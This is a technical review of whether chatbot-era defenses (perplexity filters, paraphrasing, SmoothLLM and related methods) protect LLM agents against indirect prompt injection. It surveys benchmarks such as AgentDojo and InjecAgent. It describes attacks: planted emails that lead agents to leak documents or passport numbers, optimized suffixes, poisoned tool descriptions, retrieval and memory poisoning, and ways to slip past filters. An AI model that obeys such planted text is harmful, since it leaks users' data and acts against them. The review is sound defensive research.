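# Do input defenses built for chatbots protect agents that read untrusted tool outputs?

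## What changes when the model reads tool outputs

A chatbot takes a prompt from one person and returns an answer to that person. At first, developers worried mostly that the user might word a request cleverly enough to make the model produce text they had forbidden. To prevent this, they built chat-era defenses, programs that inspect or alter a single user prompt before the chatbot answers it.

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reads each result and decides what to do next. A tool can be any function the surrounding software provides, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or paying a bill. The text a tool returns is called a tool output, and strangers write much of it. It is unclear whether defenses built for chatbots still help in this setting. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds it unclear how to transfer them to agents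 and reports few systematic studies of the question.

### The agent loop, with one bad email in it

When a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's unread messages, the software around the model sends it the request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call to fetch unread mail. The software runs the call and adds the result, say twelve emails, to the context, which is the accumulated text the model reads at every step. The model then rereads the whole context and may open an attachment, check a calendar date that one of the emails mentions, or write the summary and stop. The full sequence of tool calls, tool outputs and model decisions is the trajectory of the task.

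Suppose an assistant fetches twelve emails for a user. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth comes from an attacker and contains instructions to send private documents to an outside address. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a login or access to the user's prompt. The user's request and the attacker's instructions are now both text in the model's context, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it calls the send-mail function, and the software runs that call like any other.

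Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, a third party plants text in data the agent will read, so that the agent serves the third party instead of the user. They observed that people had previously assumed the user prompted the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. Their list of delivery routes included emails and web pages that a search might retrieve. They also foresaw a worm, in which an assistant that can read and send mail could pass the planted text on to the next mailbox.

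The wording of the user's request matters too. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users, warns that very broad instructions, such as "review all my email and do whatever is needed", make it easier for planted text to mislead the model. An agent asked to deal with the inbox, unlike one asked only to summarize it, has a reason to send email, so an attacker's instruction to send something looks like part of the job.

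### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce content its developer forbids. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking subverts the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

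The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the email example the user is innocent and has made an ordinary, harmless request. A defense that checks only the user's prompt would therefore miss the attack, which is in the tool output.

Indirect injection also shifts the harm to the user. A Fortune (2025) report on agents that operate a web browser gave the examples of an agent that shares the user's emails or drains the user's bank account. A jailbroken chatbot, by contrast, gives its user the forbidden text they asked for, and any harm falls on other people or on the developer.

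Filters have trouble with tool outputs mainly because the act an attacker requests can be an ordinary one. A classifier can learn to recognize requests for weapon-making instructions, which are objectionable whoever makes them, but an attacker may only want the agent to send an email. In the travel tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, a user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and an attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. Both are hotel bookings through the same tool. The second is an attack only because the user never asked for Paris, and nothing in the planted text shows that.

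Some attacks blur this boundary. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick users into pasting a planted prompt into the chat, so the malicious text arrives through the user's prompt and a defense built for chatbots can at least inspect it. Attackers can also plant text meant to elicit forbidden content. But an email agent has to withstand the standard case, in which an attacker tries to get it to take an ordinary action on behalf of the wrong person.

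### What the chat-era defenses take for granted

Input defenses built for chatbots fall into three families. Filtering rejects a prompt whose wording looks statistically unlike normal language. Perturbation rewords the prompt, or randomly changes copies of it, so that an attack string that depends on exact wording stops working. Classification uses a separate model to label the prompt safe or unsafe. One example is Llama Guard (2023), which the bibliography of *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists under a title that describes it as a safeguard for "human-ai conversations". All three families depend on the same assumptions about the conversation, and none of those assumptions holds for the email agent.

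Input defenses built for chatbots assume that the attacker is the user. This is the easiest assumption to fix, since a developer can move the filter from the user's prompt to the tool outputs, though Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems did not filter the text they retrieved. Moving the filter changes which text it inspects but not what it looks for. A classifier trained to detect requests for forbidden content will still check for those requests when it scans an inbox, even though the attacker's email doesn't contain any.

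Chatbot defenses are also designed for one short prompt, whereas an agent's context is long and mostly written by people other than the user. Tasks in AgentDojo involve up to 7,000 tokens of data (a token is a word or a piece of one) plus 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions, and can require 18 tool calls in a row. An attacker may need to add only two sentences, and can choose where to put them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool output worked best, with average success of up to 70% against GPT-4o. The attacker can also split the injection across sources. Greshake and colleagues describe a small first injection that makes the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere, so a filter that scans an email containing the first injection checks only the pointer to the second.

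The assumption that bad text is recognizable by itself has become less reliable. It held up fairly well while attackers used crude commands to disregard earlier instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible pretexts. Classifiers between the agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked in half of the tests.

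Harmless text causes the opposite problem, because it often contains instructions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give the example of a checkout page that tells visitors to log in first. An agent that ignores this instruction cannot buy anything. They add that the same instruction can be trustworthy in an official part of a page but not in a customer review. In the inbox, a manager's request to forward a file to accounting and an attacker's request to forward a file to a stranger may differ only in one address. A detector, which is a separate model that scores whether text contains an injection, cannot tell from the sentence alone which request is malicious. It would also need to know who the sender is and what the user asked for.

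If a chatbot's defense wrongly blocks a harmless question, the user rewords it and loses ten seconds. An agent that stops halfway through a task may have made only the booking or only the payment. If the defense aborts whenever it finds an injection, anyone who can send a suspicious email can also stop the agent from summarizing the user's inbox. Dropping the flagged email instead keeps the agent running, but a false alarm then removes a real message from the summary, and the user has no way of noticing.

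The models themselves also rarely refuse. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as agents with command-line access and planted injections in files, program output and other material the agents had to read. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, so in most runs the agent neither complied nor objected and just went on with its work. A monitoring system that relies on refusals to detect attacks would miss almost all of them.

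Finally, chat-era defenses assume that one decision is enough. A chatbot's defense judges the prompt once, and a second check can still stop the answer before the user reads it. An agent acts during its run, so it may already have sent the documents out by the time the summary reaches the user, when checking the summary is too late. *LLM agents security duality* similarly notes that guardrails that read only text do not capture tool calls, some of which cannot be undone. Each new tool output also requires a new decision, and the defense has to get every one right, on harmless and malicious text alike, while an attacker needs only one miss.

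### What "carrying over" requires, in numbers

A chat-era defense carries over to agents if a developer can apply it to tool outputs and get three results together: attacks rarely succeed, the agent still does the user's work, and the defense seldom raises a false alarm. All three are necessary because each is trivial to achieve alone. For example, an agent that reads no email is immune to malicious email, but it can't do work thatRequires reading email. No agreed threshold exists for any of the three. Zero successful attacks is probably too much to ask, since OpenAI wrote in December 2025, in a passage Fortune quotes, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

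The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured both without an attack (benign utility) and with one (utility under attack). Suppose a tester prepares 100 inboxes of twelve harmless emails each and runs the email agent on every inbox twice, once as it is and once with the attacker's email replacing one of the twelve. In the clean runs, the agent writes a correct summary 80 times, so benign utility is 80%. In the attacked runs, it sends the documents away 30 times and writes a correct summary 70 times, so ASR is 30% and utility under attack is 70%.

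Those last two figures add up to 100 only by coincidence. In 20 of the attacked runs, for example, the agent might have both leaked the documents and written a good summary. Papers differ in how they count such runs. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user's task without adversarial side effects, so utility here would be 50%. *SecOPD* (2026), which evaluates a training-based defense on the same benchmark, counts success at the user's task and notes that the metrics are not mutually exclusive, so utility would be 70%. Readers need to know which convention each paper follows before they can interpret a 20-point gap between two papers.

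Evaluating a detector requires two more numbers. The first is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. A detector outputs a score, and its operator chooses the threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more injections but also raises more false alarms. The second number, detection at 1% FPR, is the share of injections caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless texts are flagged. Suppose the tester runs a detector on 1,000 harmless and 200 malicious emails. At one threshold, it flags 10 harmless emails and 120 malicious ones, so its FPR is 1% and its detection at 1% FPR is 60%. At a lower threshold, it might catch 170 of the malicious emails, or 85%, but flag 50 harmless ones, an FPR of 5%. An advertisement that mentions only the 85% omits the false-positive rate, which matters to users whose legitimate mail is flagged.

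Even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections when attacks are rare. If one email in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 emails this detector catches 60 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 harmless messages, about 17 false alarms for every attack it catches.

The table compares two defenses on the same invented inboxes. One drops every email that contains any instruction, and the other drops every email the detector flags at a 1% false positive rate. For simplicity, we assume that the detector's errors are independent of one another and of the agent's errors.

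| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Drop every email with an instruction in it | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Drop emails flagged at 1% FPR | 71% | 68% | 12% |

Benign utility falls by nine points in the last row because each inbox holds twelve emails. At an error rate of 1% per email, the defense removes at least one harmless message from about one inbox in nine, and a summary that omits a message counts as a failure. Neither defense works for this agent as it does for a chatbot, because the first makes the agent unusable and the second still lets it leak documents from one attacked inbox in eight.

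Real results can look much like the middle row. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on customer-service tasks with a GPT-4o agent. It cut ASR from 56% to zero, but it also cut benign utility from 52% to 7%. ASR can also be zero without any defense. In the AgentDojo trials of *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default instructions, but the trajectories showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the task left their details unclear. *Render Before Reading* therefore rewrote the instructions to tell the agent that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would count less as security.

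### Four benchmarks and their gaps

Most of the published evidence on these defenses comes from a few benchmarks that define "agent" differently. A defense can score well on one of them for reasons that have little to do with how well it would protect an agent reading a real inbox.

BIPIA, introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023), is the oldest of the four and the closest to ordinary chatbot use. It covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarizing news articles. It has 50 types of attack with five instructions each, for a total of 250 attacker goals, half for training defenses and half for testing. Each goal is placed at the beginning, middle or end of the outside text. Combining the test documents, goals and positions gives 86,250 test prompts;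 the email portion, for example, is 50 emails times 75 goals times 3 positions. GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 31% of all test prompts, including 15% of those with email questions and 39% of those asking for summaries, perhaps because the summary prompts end with the outside text, whereas the others end with the user's question.

The model in BIPIA has no tools. It reads one prompt and writes one answer, and the attack succeeds if the answer follows the injected instruction. BIPIA can therefore test whether a model obeys text it should only read, and it supplies many texts for training and testing detectors. It cannot test whether an agent would have sent the documents, or whether the agent could still have finished a multi-step task with a filter in place.

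*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added the tool call. It has 17 user requests, each leading to a tool output that an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. It also has 62 attacker goals, 30 that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data and email it out. Pairing every request with every goal gives 1,054 cases. Each case begins as if the agent had already made the right first call. The tester gives the agent the poisoned output and checks whether its next call serves the attacker. Where theft takes two steps, GPT-4 simulates one further tool output. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 with a standard reasoning prompt succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when a fixed phrase reinforced the planted instruction. With Claude 2, the same phrase lowered the rate from 11% to 3%, an early hint that heavy-handed injections can be easier to recognize.

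Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that InjecAgent simplifies attacks. The field that the attacker controls contains only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker could bury it in a friendly email. The instruction is always reinforced with the same phrase, which a developer could filter out. No attack takes more than two steps. Bhagwatkar and colleagues raise a larger problem for judging defenses. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, because its tool outputs are written in advance and the user's task never gets finished, so a defense that deleted every tool output would get a perfect score.

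τ-bench has the reverse gap. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer and reveals what it wants over several messages. The agent has to follow a written company policy and may read and change a database of orders or flights. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. Yao and colleagues also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways to choose *k* trials from a set. Six successes in eight trials give a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of only 54%. GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single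 attempt but managed fewer than 25% eight times out of eight.

τ-bench includes no attacker. It is useful for measuring how much a defense disrupts an agent's legitimate work, and its simulated customer makes it more realistic than most benchmarks. Measuring ASR on it requires adding attacks, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with data-stealing attacks from a separate testing framework. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, makes the customer-service tasks harder but keeps the focus on legitimate work. It adds 114 telecom tasks in which, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the customer and the agent can call tools.

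AgentDojo tests agents on user tasks and injection attacks together, and most of the defenses that matter for agents have a score on it. Debenedetti and colleagues built four working environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The environments contain 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals and 74 tools. Pairing tasks with goals inside each environment gives 629 attack cases. The agent has to plan its tool calls and finish the task, and its actions change the environment's state. Short programs then inspect that state to decide whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

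The benchmark has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1. According to the breakdown in *SecOPD*, all of the growth is in the workspace environment, which went from 240 cases to 560. Email, calendar and file tasks now make up 59% of the benchmark, up from 38% in the original, so averages over all cases in 2024 and 2026 papers are not directly comparable.

AgentDojo's scoring has also had faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the planted text sometimes overwrote something the task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Other checks were too strict and failed an agent for sending one more message than expected. After repairs, an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%, so some of the harm that earlier papers attributed to injections came from scoring errors.

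The benchmark's omissions are harder to repair. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are fairly simple, that the agents handle only text, and that every task starts from an empty context, which rules out testing injections designed to take effect during a later request. They meant others to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises repeatedly against the specific defense under test. But many papers report only a static attack, which uses the same text against every defense, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that all five benchmarks it reviews rely on ready-made attack templates.

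Li and colleagues point out that AgentDojo contains hardly any helpful instructions from third parties. Its tasks take 3.49 steps on average, and only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of something it has read. A filter that strips every instruction out of every tool output therefore looks safe on AgentDojo and loses almost no utility. To test for this problem, Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps and each include at least one legitimate instruction for the agent to read. Several well-known detectors pushed utility close to zero on AgentDyn. An inbox is much more like AgentDyn than AgentDojo, because many emails from colleagues contain instructions, just as an attacker's email does.

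## Testing perplexity filters, paraphrasing and random perturbation

In 2023, researchers found they could jailbreak a chatbot by adding a string of gibberish to a forbidden request. The best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses a model's own gradients to choose the string token by token until the model complies. These strings look nothing like ordinary writing, and perplexity filters use that to detect them. Paraphrasing and random perturbation alter the input instead, because most of the strings stop working if a few of their characters change.

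None of these defenses requires retraining the model, so a developer can apply them to tool outputs with little work. How well they protect agents depends on whether attacks on agents share the weaknesses of the adversarial strings the defenses were designed to stop.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Jain and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, and Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, both examined it as a defense against jailbreaks in 2023. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

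PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short string of gibberish can go undetected in a long email. Suppose a 400-token email has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The email's perplexity rises only to 26, which is unremarkable. The windowed variant solves this by averaging the negative log-probabilities inside each short window and comparing the highest window with the threshold. A 20-token window containing only the gibberish has a perplexity of 5,000.

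The most detailed agent-side test is in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 to summarize an email containing an injection that tried to make it send the user's passport number to the attacker. They generated the injections with three automated attacks. Beam Search builds a suffix of odd tokens, much as GCG does. Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) produce fluent language by having a model propose wordings and keep the ones that score well.

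At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, the perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search injections on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the Actor Critic or TAP injections on either model. Shi and colleagues also tested several window sizes against gibberish. A 20-token window worked best, detecting 81% with no false positives and about 90% at a 1% false-positive rate.

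A filter that catches three quarters of the gibberish may still not stop the attack. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with a calendar invitation in place of the email, the best Beam Search injection succeeded 98% of the time despite a filter calibrated to a 1% false positive rate. This is probably because the test scored each attack by its most successful injection, and an attacker who generates several strings needs only one that falls under the threshold. TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time.

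The perplexity threshold is also harder to set for agents. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and may cause false positives. An email agent reads some of this material, but a coding or database agent reads mostly this. Calibrating a threshold on emails doesn't establish its false-positive rate on log files, so a developer would have to calibrate one for each tool.

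### Paraphrasing

In the paraphrasing defense, a second model rewrites each tool output, and the agent reads only the rewritten version. Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrasing for chat, on the theory that a paraphraser keeps a prompt's meaning but doesn't copy a jailbreak's gibberish suffix token for token. The chatbot then receives only the forbidden request, which it refuses.

A faithful paraphrase should also preserve the meaning of an injected instruction. Shi and colleagues still expected small changes in wording to weaken many injections. The table shows attack success before and after paraphrasing for the best injection each attack found.

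| Model and task | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, email | 84% → 0% | 98% → 1% | 82% → 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, email | 99% → 1% | 98% → 0% | 88% → 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B, email | 96% → 17% | 76% → 3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, calendar | 99% → 18% | 97% → 53% | 100% → 77% |

Shi and colleagues describe the result on Gemini 1.5 as close to zero across all attacks, but they report that under TAP the assistant leaked a passport number in 36% and 40% of runs. Those rates are too high to consider the assistant protected.

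Actor Critic writes fluent text, so its collapse on Gemini 1.5 needs a different explanation from Beam Search's. The search itself probably makes the text brittle, because an attack that tries thousands of wordings and keeps the best one may rely on details that a paraphraser changes. Translation has a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues translated TAP's injections into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, 74% became less successful, especially those that had worked best in English.

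Paraphrasing was much less effective on Gemini 2.0 than in the earlier test. Both the model and the task had changed, so it's unclear which caused the difference, but results from one model generation don't reliably predict results for the next. Attackers can succeed more often by optimizing against the paraphraser, and TAP reached a 95% success rate this way.

Paraphrasing's effect on ordinary work is less clear. An automated rater scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's summaries of harmless emails 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it, so the summaries didn't get worse. But a summary can omit an invoice number and still read well, while an agent that has to pay the invoice needs the exact number. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing could harm prompts with many details and that their data might not capture this.

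The paraphraser also has to finish before the agent can read anything, whereas a classifier can run alongside the agent. The paraphraser might refuse to restate a text that looks malicious, which Shi and colleagues count as an extra layer of filtering. A refusal is fine if the attacker wrote the whole email, but if the attacker wrote one of fifty reviews on a shop page, the agent would also lose the other forty-nine.

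### SmoothLLM and its relatives

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, turned the fragility of gibberish into an algorithm for chatbots:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change *q*% of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces characters with random ones, an "insert" adds random characters, and a "patch" overwrites one continuous stretch.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy.
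3. Have a judge label each response 1 if it contains forbidden content and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Take a majority vote on the labels, then return a randomly chosen response that agrees with the majority.

The algorithm uses multiple copies because one round of noise might miss the important characters. It perturbs the whole prompt because the location of the suffix is unknown, and there may not be one.

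On the open chatbots Vicuna and Llama 2, swapping 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix brought attack success below 1%. That experiment changed only the suffix and used no vote, so it measures how brittle the suffixes were. Robey and colleagues reported that the full algorithm greatly reduced the success of GCG and three other jailbreaks, with a modest loss in the chatbot's ordinary performance.

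They also derived the probability that the vote succeeds. If α is the chance that a single perturbed copy fails to jailbreak the model, then with a threshold of one half the defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*

where *t* is the number of harmless responses. If noise disables the suffix in 80% of copies, a vote over ten copies succeeds 99.4% of the time. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the suffix change. This is a reasonable model of gibberish. It is a poor model of an English sentence, which people and language models can both read with typos in it.

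Erase-and-check, a related defense that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deletes text instead of scrambling it. It removes stretches of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the whole prompt if any version looks harmful. The number of checks grows with the length of the text, and Robey and colleagues considered the computation prohibitive even for most jailbreaks. For a 7,000-token tool output, which is within the range of AgentDojo's tasks, removing every continuous block of up to 20 tokens would take about 140,000 checks. Most of these checks would also be ineffective, because deleting the noise around an injection exposes a request to send an email, which a safety filter does not flag as harmful.

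RA-LLM (Robustly Aligned LLM), from Cao and colleagues in 2024, drops random tokens from several copies of a prompt and rejects the prompt if the model refuses enough of the copies. The defense therefore relies on the model to refuse once the deletions have broken the jailbreak. But Nguyen and colleagues found that agents rarely refuse injections explicitly. If agents also rarely refuse injections with tokens removed, RA-LLM would have almost no refusals to count.

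### Poisoned tools and documents

Agents often choose from a catalog of tools that outsiders can add to. A retriever first picks the tools whose descriptions best match the user's request by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts. The model then selects which of those tools to call. An attacker's malicious tool must be selected at both steps to be called.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Allies to Adversaries*, used a single tool description to attack both tool retrieval and tool calling. A suffix built with gradients made the retriever pick the tool, and ordinary English got the model to call it. They then applied SmoothLLM's random character swaps at *q* = 5%. They don't mention a number of copies or a vote, so their test is best read as a test of the swaps alone, not of the full SmoothLLM defense.

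| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with swaps | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever picks the malicious tool | 99.21% | 41.71% | 99.21% | 31.10% |
| Model calls the malicious tool | 99.21% | 39.85% | 81.99% | 18.77% |
| Calls as a share of retrievals | 100% | 96% | 83% | 60% |

The noise broke the suffix, and the retriever picked the tool much less often. But when the tool reached GPT-4o mini, the model still called it 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defense mainly affects the retriever and doesn't strongly prevent the model from calling the tool. That conclusion fits GPT-4o mini better than Llama 3, which called the tool in 60% of the cases where it was retrieved, down from 83%.

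Results after the call were also mixed. The malicious tool's reply was meant to make the agent abandon its task. The swaps cut the success rate of this attack from 100% to 21% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 30% to 25% on Llama 3. They also made the retriever worse at finding legitimate tools, which is a serious drawback because the agent needs those tools to do its tasks.

Perplexity separated the suffixes from normal text in the same study. Malicious tools with a gradient-built suffix had a mean perplexity of 267, against 13 for genuine tools. But Wang and colleagues also built a version without gradients, using likely user requests as the description. Its mean perplexity was 16, too close to that of genuine tools for a threshold to separate them. On requests that the attacker hadn't seen, however, ToolBench's retriever picked this version 5% to 26% of the time, depending on the topic, compared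 with 39% to 56% for the version with the suffix.

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used no gibberish in their attack. A language model repeatedly rewrote a tool's name and description, keeping the version that agents chose most often. Each task offered five equivalent tools, so an unbiased agent would choose each about 20% of the time. DeepSeek chose the rewritten tool 82% of the time, and Llama 3.1, the most resistant of the six models, chose it 34% of the time.

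A perplexity filter could not separate manipulated descriptions from original ones because their perplexity distributions overlapped almost completely. The manipulated descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average, so catching them would have meant flagging text for being too predictable. They did tend to be longer, and Sneh and colleagues suggest that a small classifier could combine length with perplexity.

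Paraphrasing did better. Sneh and colleagues had each model rewrite the descriptions in an objective style before choosing a tool. Against a fixed, hand-written passage of praise, this cut the average selection rate across the six models from 65% to 27%. Against ToolTweak, it cut the rate from 56% to 39%, still about twice the fair share. Part of the remaining bias may come from the tool names, which strongly influence selection and which the paraphraser did not change.

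Paraphrasing removed most of the effect of the hand-written praise, even though the praise was fluent, because the paraphraser was told to "restate this objectively". A model given that instruction drops praise, but it would keep everything if told only to "restate this". Objective rewriting suits tool descriptions because they don't need praise. The same method doesn't work for emails, because an email from a manager needs to keep its instructions.

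In document collections, as in tool catalogs, an attacker's text has to rank highly before the agent reads it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that plain malicious text never reached the top results for ordinary queries, so they put a short string of optimized tokens in front of it. With ten such tokens, the document reached the top five for an average of 94% of queries across 11 collections. In one test, a single planted email led a system of several GPT-4o agents to run a script that sent out private keys in up to 80% of trials.

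Chang and colleagues tried three defenses at the retrieval step:

- **Paraphrasing the user's query**, so that it no longer matched the optimized tokens. On most collections, the share of queries that retrieved the planted document fell by less than ten percentage points. On a collection of COVID-19 research, it fell to about 44%.
- **Perplexity filtering** on a collection of financial questions. Planted documents averaged 154 and clean ones 47, a usable gap until the attacker duplicates the text, which brings the average down to 14.
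- **Random masking**, which replaced ten tokens of the planted document with a placeholder. Retrieval stayed at 100%. Masking exactly the attacker's tokens did reduce it, but many of those were common words such as "business", which a defender would struggle to pick out.

Random masking does little to stop these attacks, mainly because it removes few of the attacker's tokens. If ten of a document's 100 tokens are the attacker's, masking ten at random removes only one of those on average, and the other nine are usually enough for the attack to work.

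Duplicating a text lowers its perplexity to roughly the square root, because perplexity is a geometric mean and a model predicts the second copy almost perfectly. A perplexity of 154 would fall to about 12. A filter that scores the text in windows should still catch the first copy.

Defenses applied to the user's prompt can also miss the attack completely. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked three kinds of agent, including one built on ReAct, a common design that alternates between reasoning and acting. They assumed the attacker could add a few entries to the agent's memory, and they left the user's prompt unchanged. With GPT-4o on a question-answering task, the ReAct agent retrieved the poisoned entries 74% of the time. It still answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% without an attack. Random deletion or a perplexity filter on the prompt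 would process only the user's harmless question, so either defense would also have to cover stored memory.

### Why fluent instructions get through

A GCG jailbreak relies entirely on a gibberish string to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, so a defense that breaks the string restores the refusal. An injection stripped of its gibberish still contains a request to send an email or call a tool. Agents routinely carry out such requests, so there is no refusal to restore.

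In Wang and colleagues' experiment, character swaps stopped the suffix from fooling the retriever, but GPT-4o mini kept following the English instructions even with 5% of their characters wrong.

Noise can even help the attacker. Shi and colleagues started with a simple injection that succeeded 4% of the time on Gemini 2.0. They randomly deleted vowels and changed capitals over 100 rounds, keeping the best version each time, and success rose to 32%. Because they selected the best versions, the result doesn't show that random noise strengthens the average injection, but it does show that Gemini could still interpret the damaged text. Shuffling the order of the words made the attack much weaker because the model could no longer interpret the instruction, but it would presumably make legitimate emails unintelligible too.

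SmoothLLM's vote weakens the defense when the noisy copies remain readable. If noise stops a fluent injection in only 30% of copies, a vote over ten copies would stop it 15% of the time, half as often as using a single noisy copy. This happens because the vote follows the majority, and the injection succeeds in most copies.

### The price of noise

Character noise also damages data that an agent has to copy exactly. A 22-character account number, such as a German IBAN, has about a 32% chance (0.95²²) of staying intact under 5% noise, and about a 10% chance at the 10% rate from the original chat experiment. A 60-character web link has less than a 5% chance of staying intact under 5% noise.

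Using ten copies doesn't fix this, because SmoothLLM votes on whether the responses are harmful and then returns one of the responses that agree with the majority. When all ten are harmless, it picks one at random, and the account number in that response will be wrong about two times in three. An IBAN contains check digits, so the bank would reject most of the damaged ones, but the amount to pay has none. A developer could exempt numbers and addresses from the noise, but this would preserve the attacker's address too.

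The second drawback is the extra computation. A chatbot that uses ten perturbed copies of each prompt makes ten model calls per question. An agent that takes 15 steps makes 150, plus another 150 if the judge is also a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that tool-calling prompts are long, so each call takes a lot of computation. Perturbing each tool output only when it arrives would not avoid the repetition, because the output stays in the context. The agent would read the original at the next step unless the software kept a perturbed version in its place.

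### Voting on actions

A chatbot can generate ten answers and discard nine unseen, but an agent's tool calls can have effects that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The software would therefore have to collect ten proposed tool calls and take the vote before executing one. This is feasible, but someone has to decide which calls count as votes for the same action.

If the vote compares only tool names, it can't distinguish a hotel booking in London from one in Paris. If it compares the full calls, uncompromised copies will often disagree. Two copies may word the same email differently, or one may open an attachment while another checks the calendar, and both may be right. With ten different proposals, there is no majority, and the agent has to stop or pick one arbitrarily.

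SmoothLLM avoids this problem in chat because its judge reduces every response to a yes or no. For an agent, the judge would have to determine whether the proposed call serves the user. A judge that could do this reliably would be a useful defense even without random perturbation.

The vote makes more sense for steps that only read data, because an agent can search a mailbox ten times with no harm beyond the extra compute, provided the search has no side effects. The vote also makes more sense for an agent that only answers questions, but such an agent is close to being a chatbot.

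### Where these defenses still help

These defenses help most where an attacker needs a brittle string, such as to get one planted document retrieved from among millions or to make a malicious tool win a search of a large catalog. An attacker whose email will be among today's unread messages doesn't need one, because the agent reads them all. A windowed perplexity filter is worth having for large document collections and tool catalogs. The operator can run it once, when someone submits the document or tool, so it adds no overhead to each task. It will miss fluent text, but Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that forcing attackers to write fluently makes the retriever pick their tools less often.

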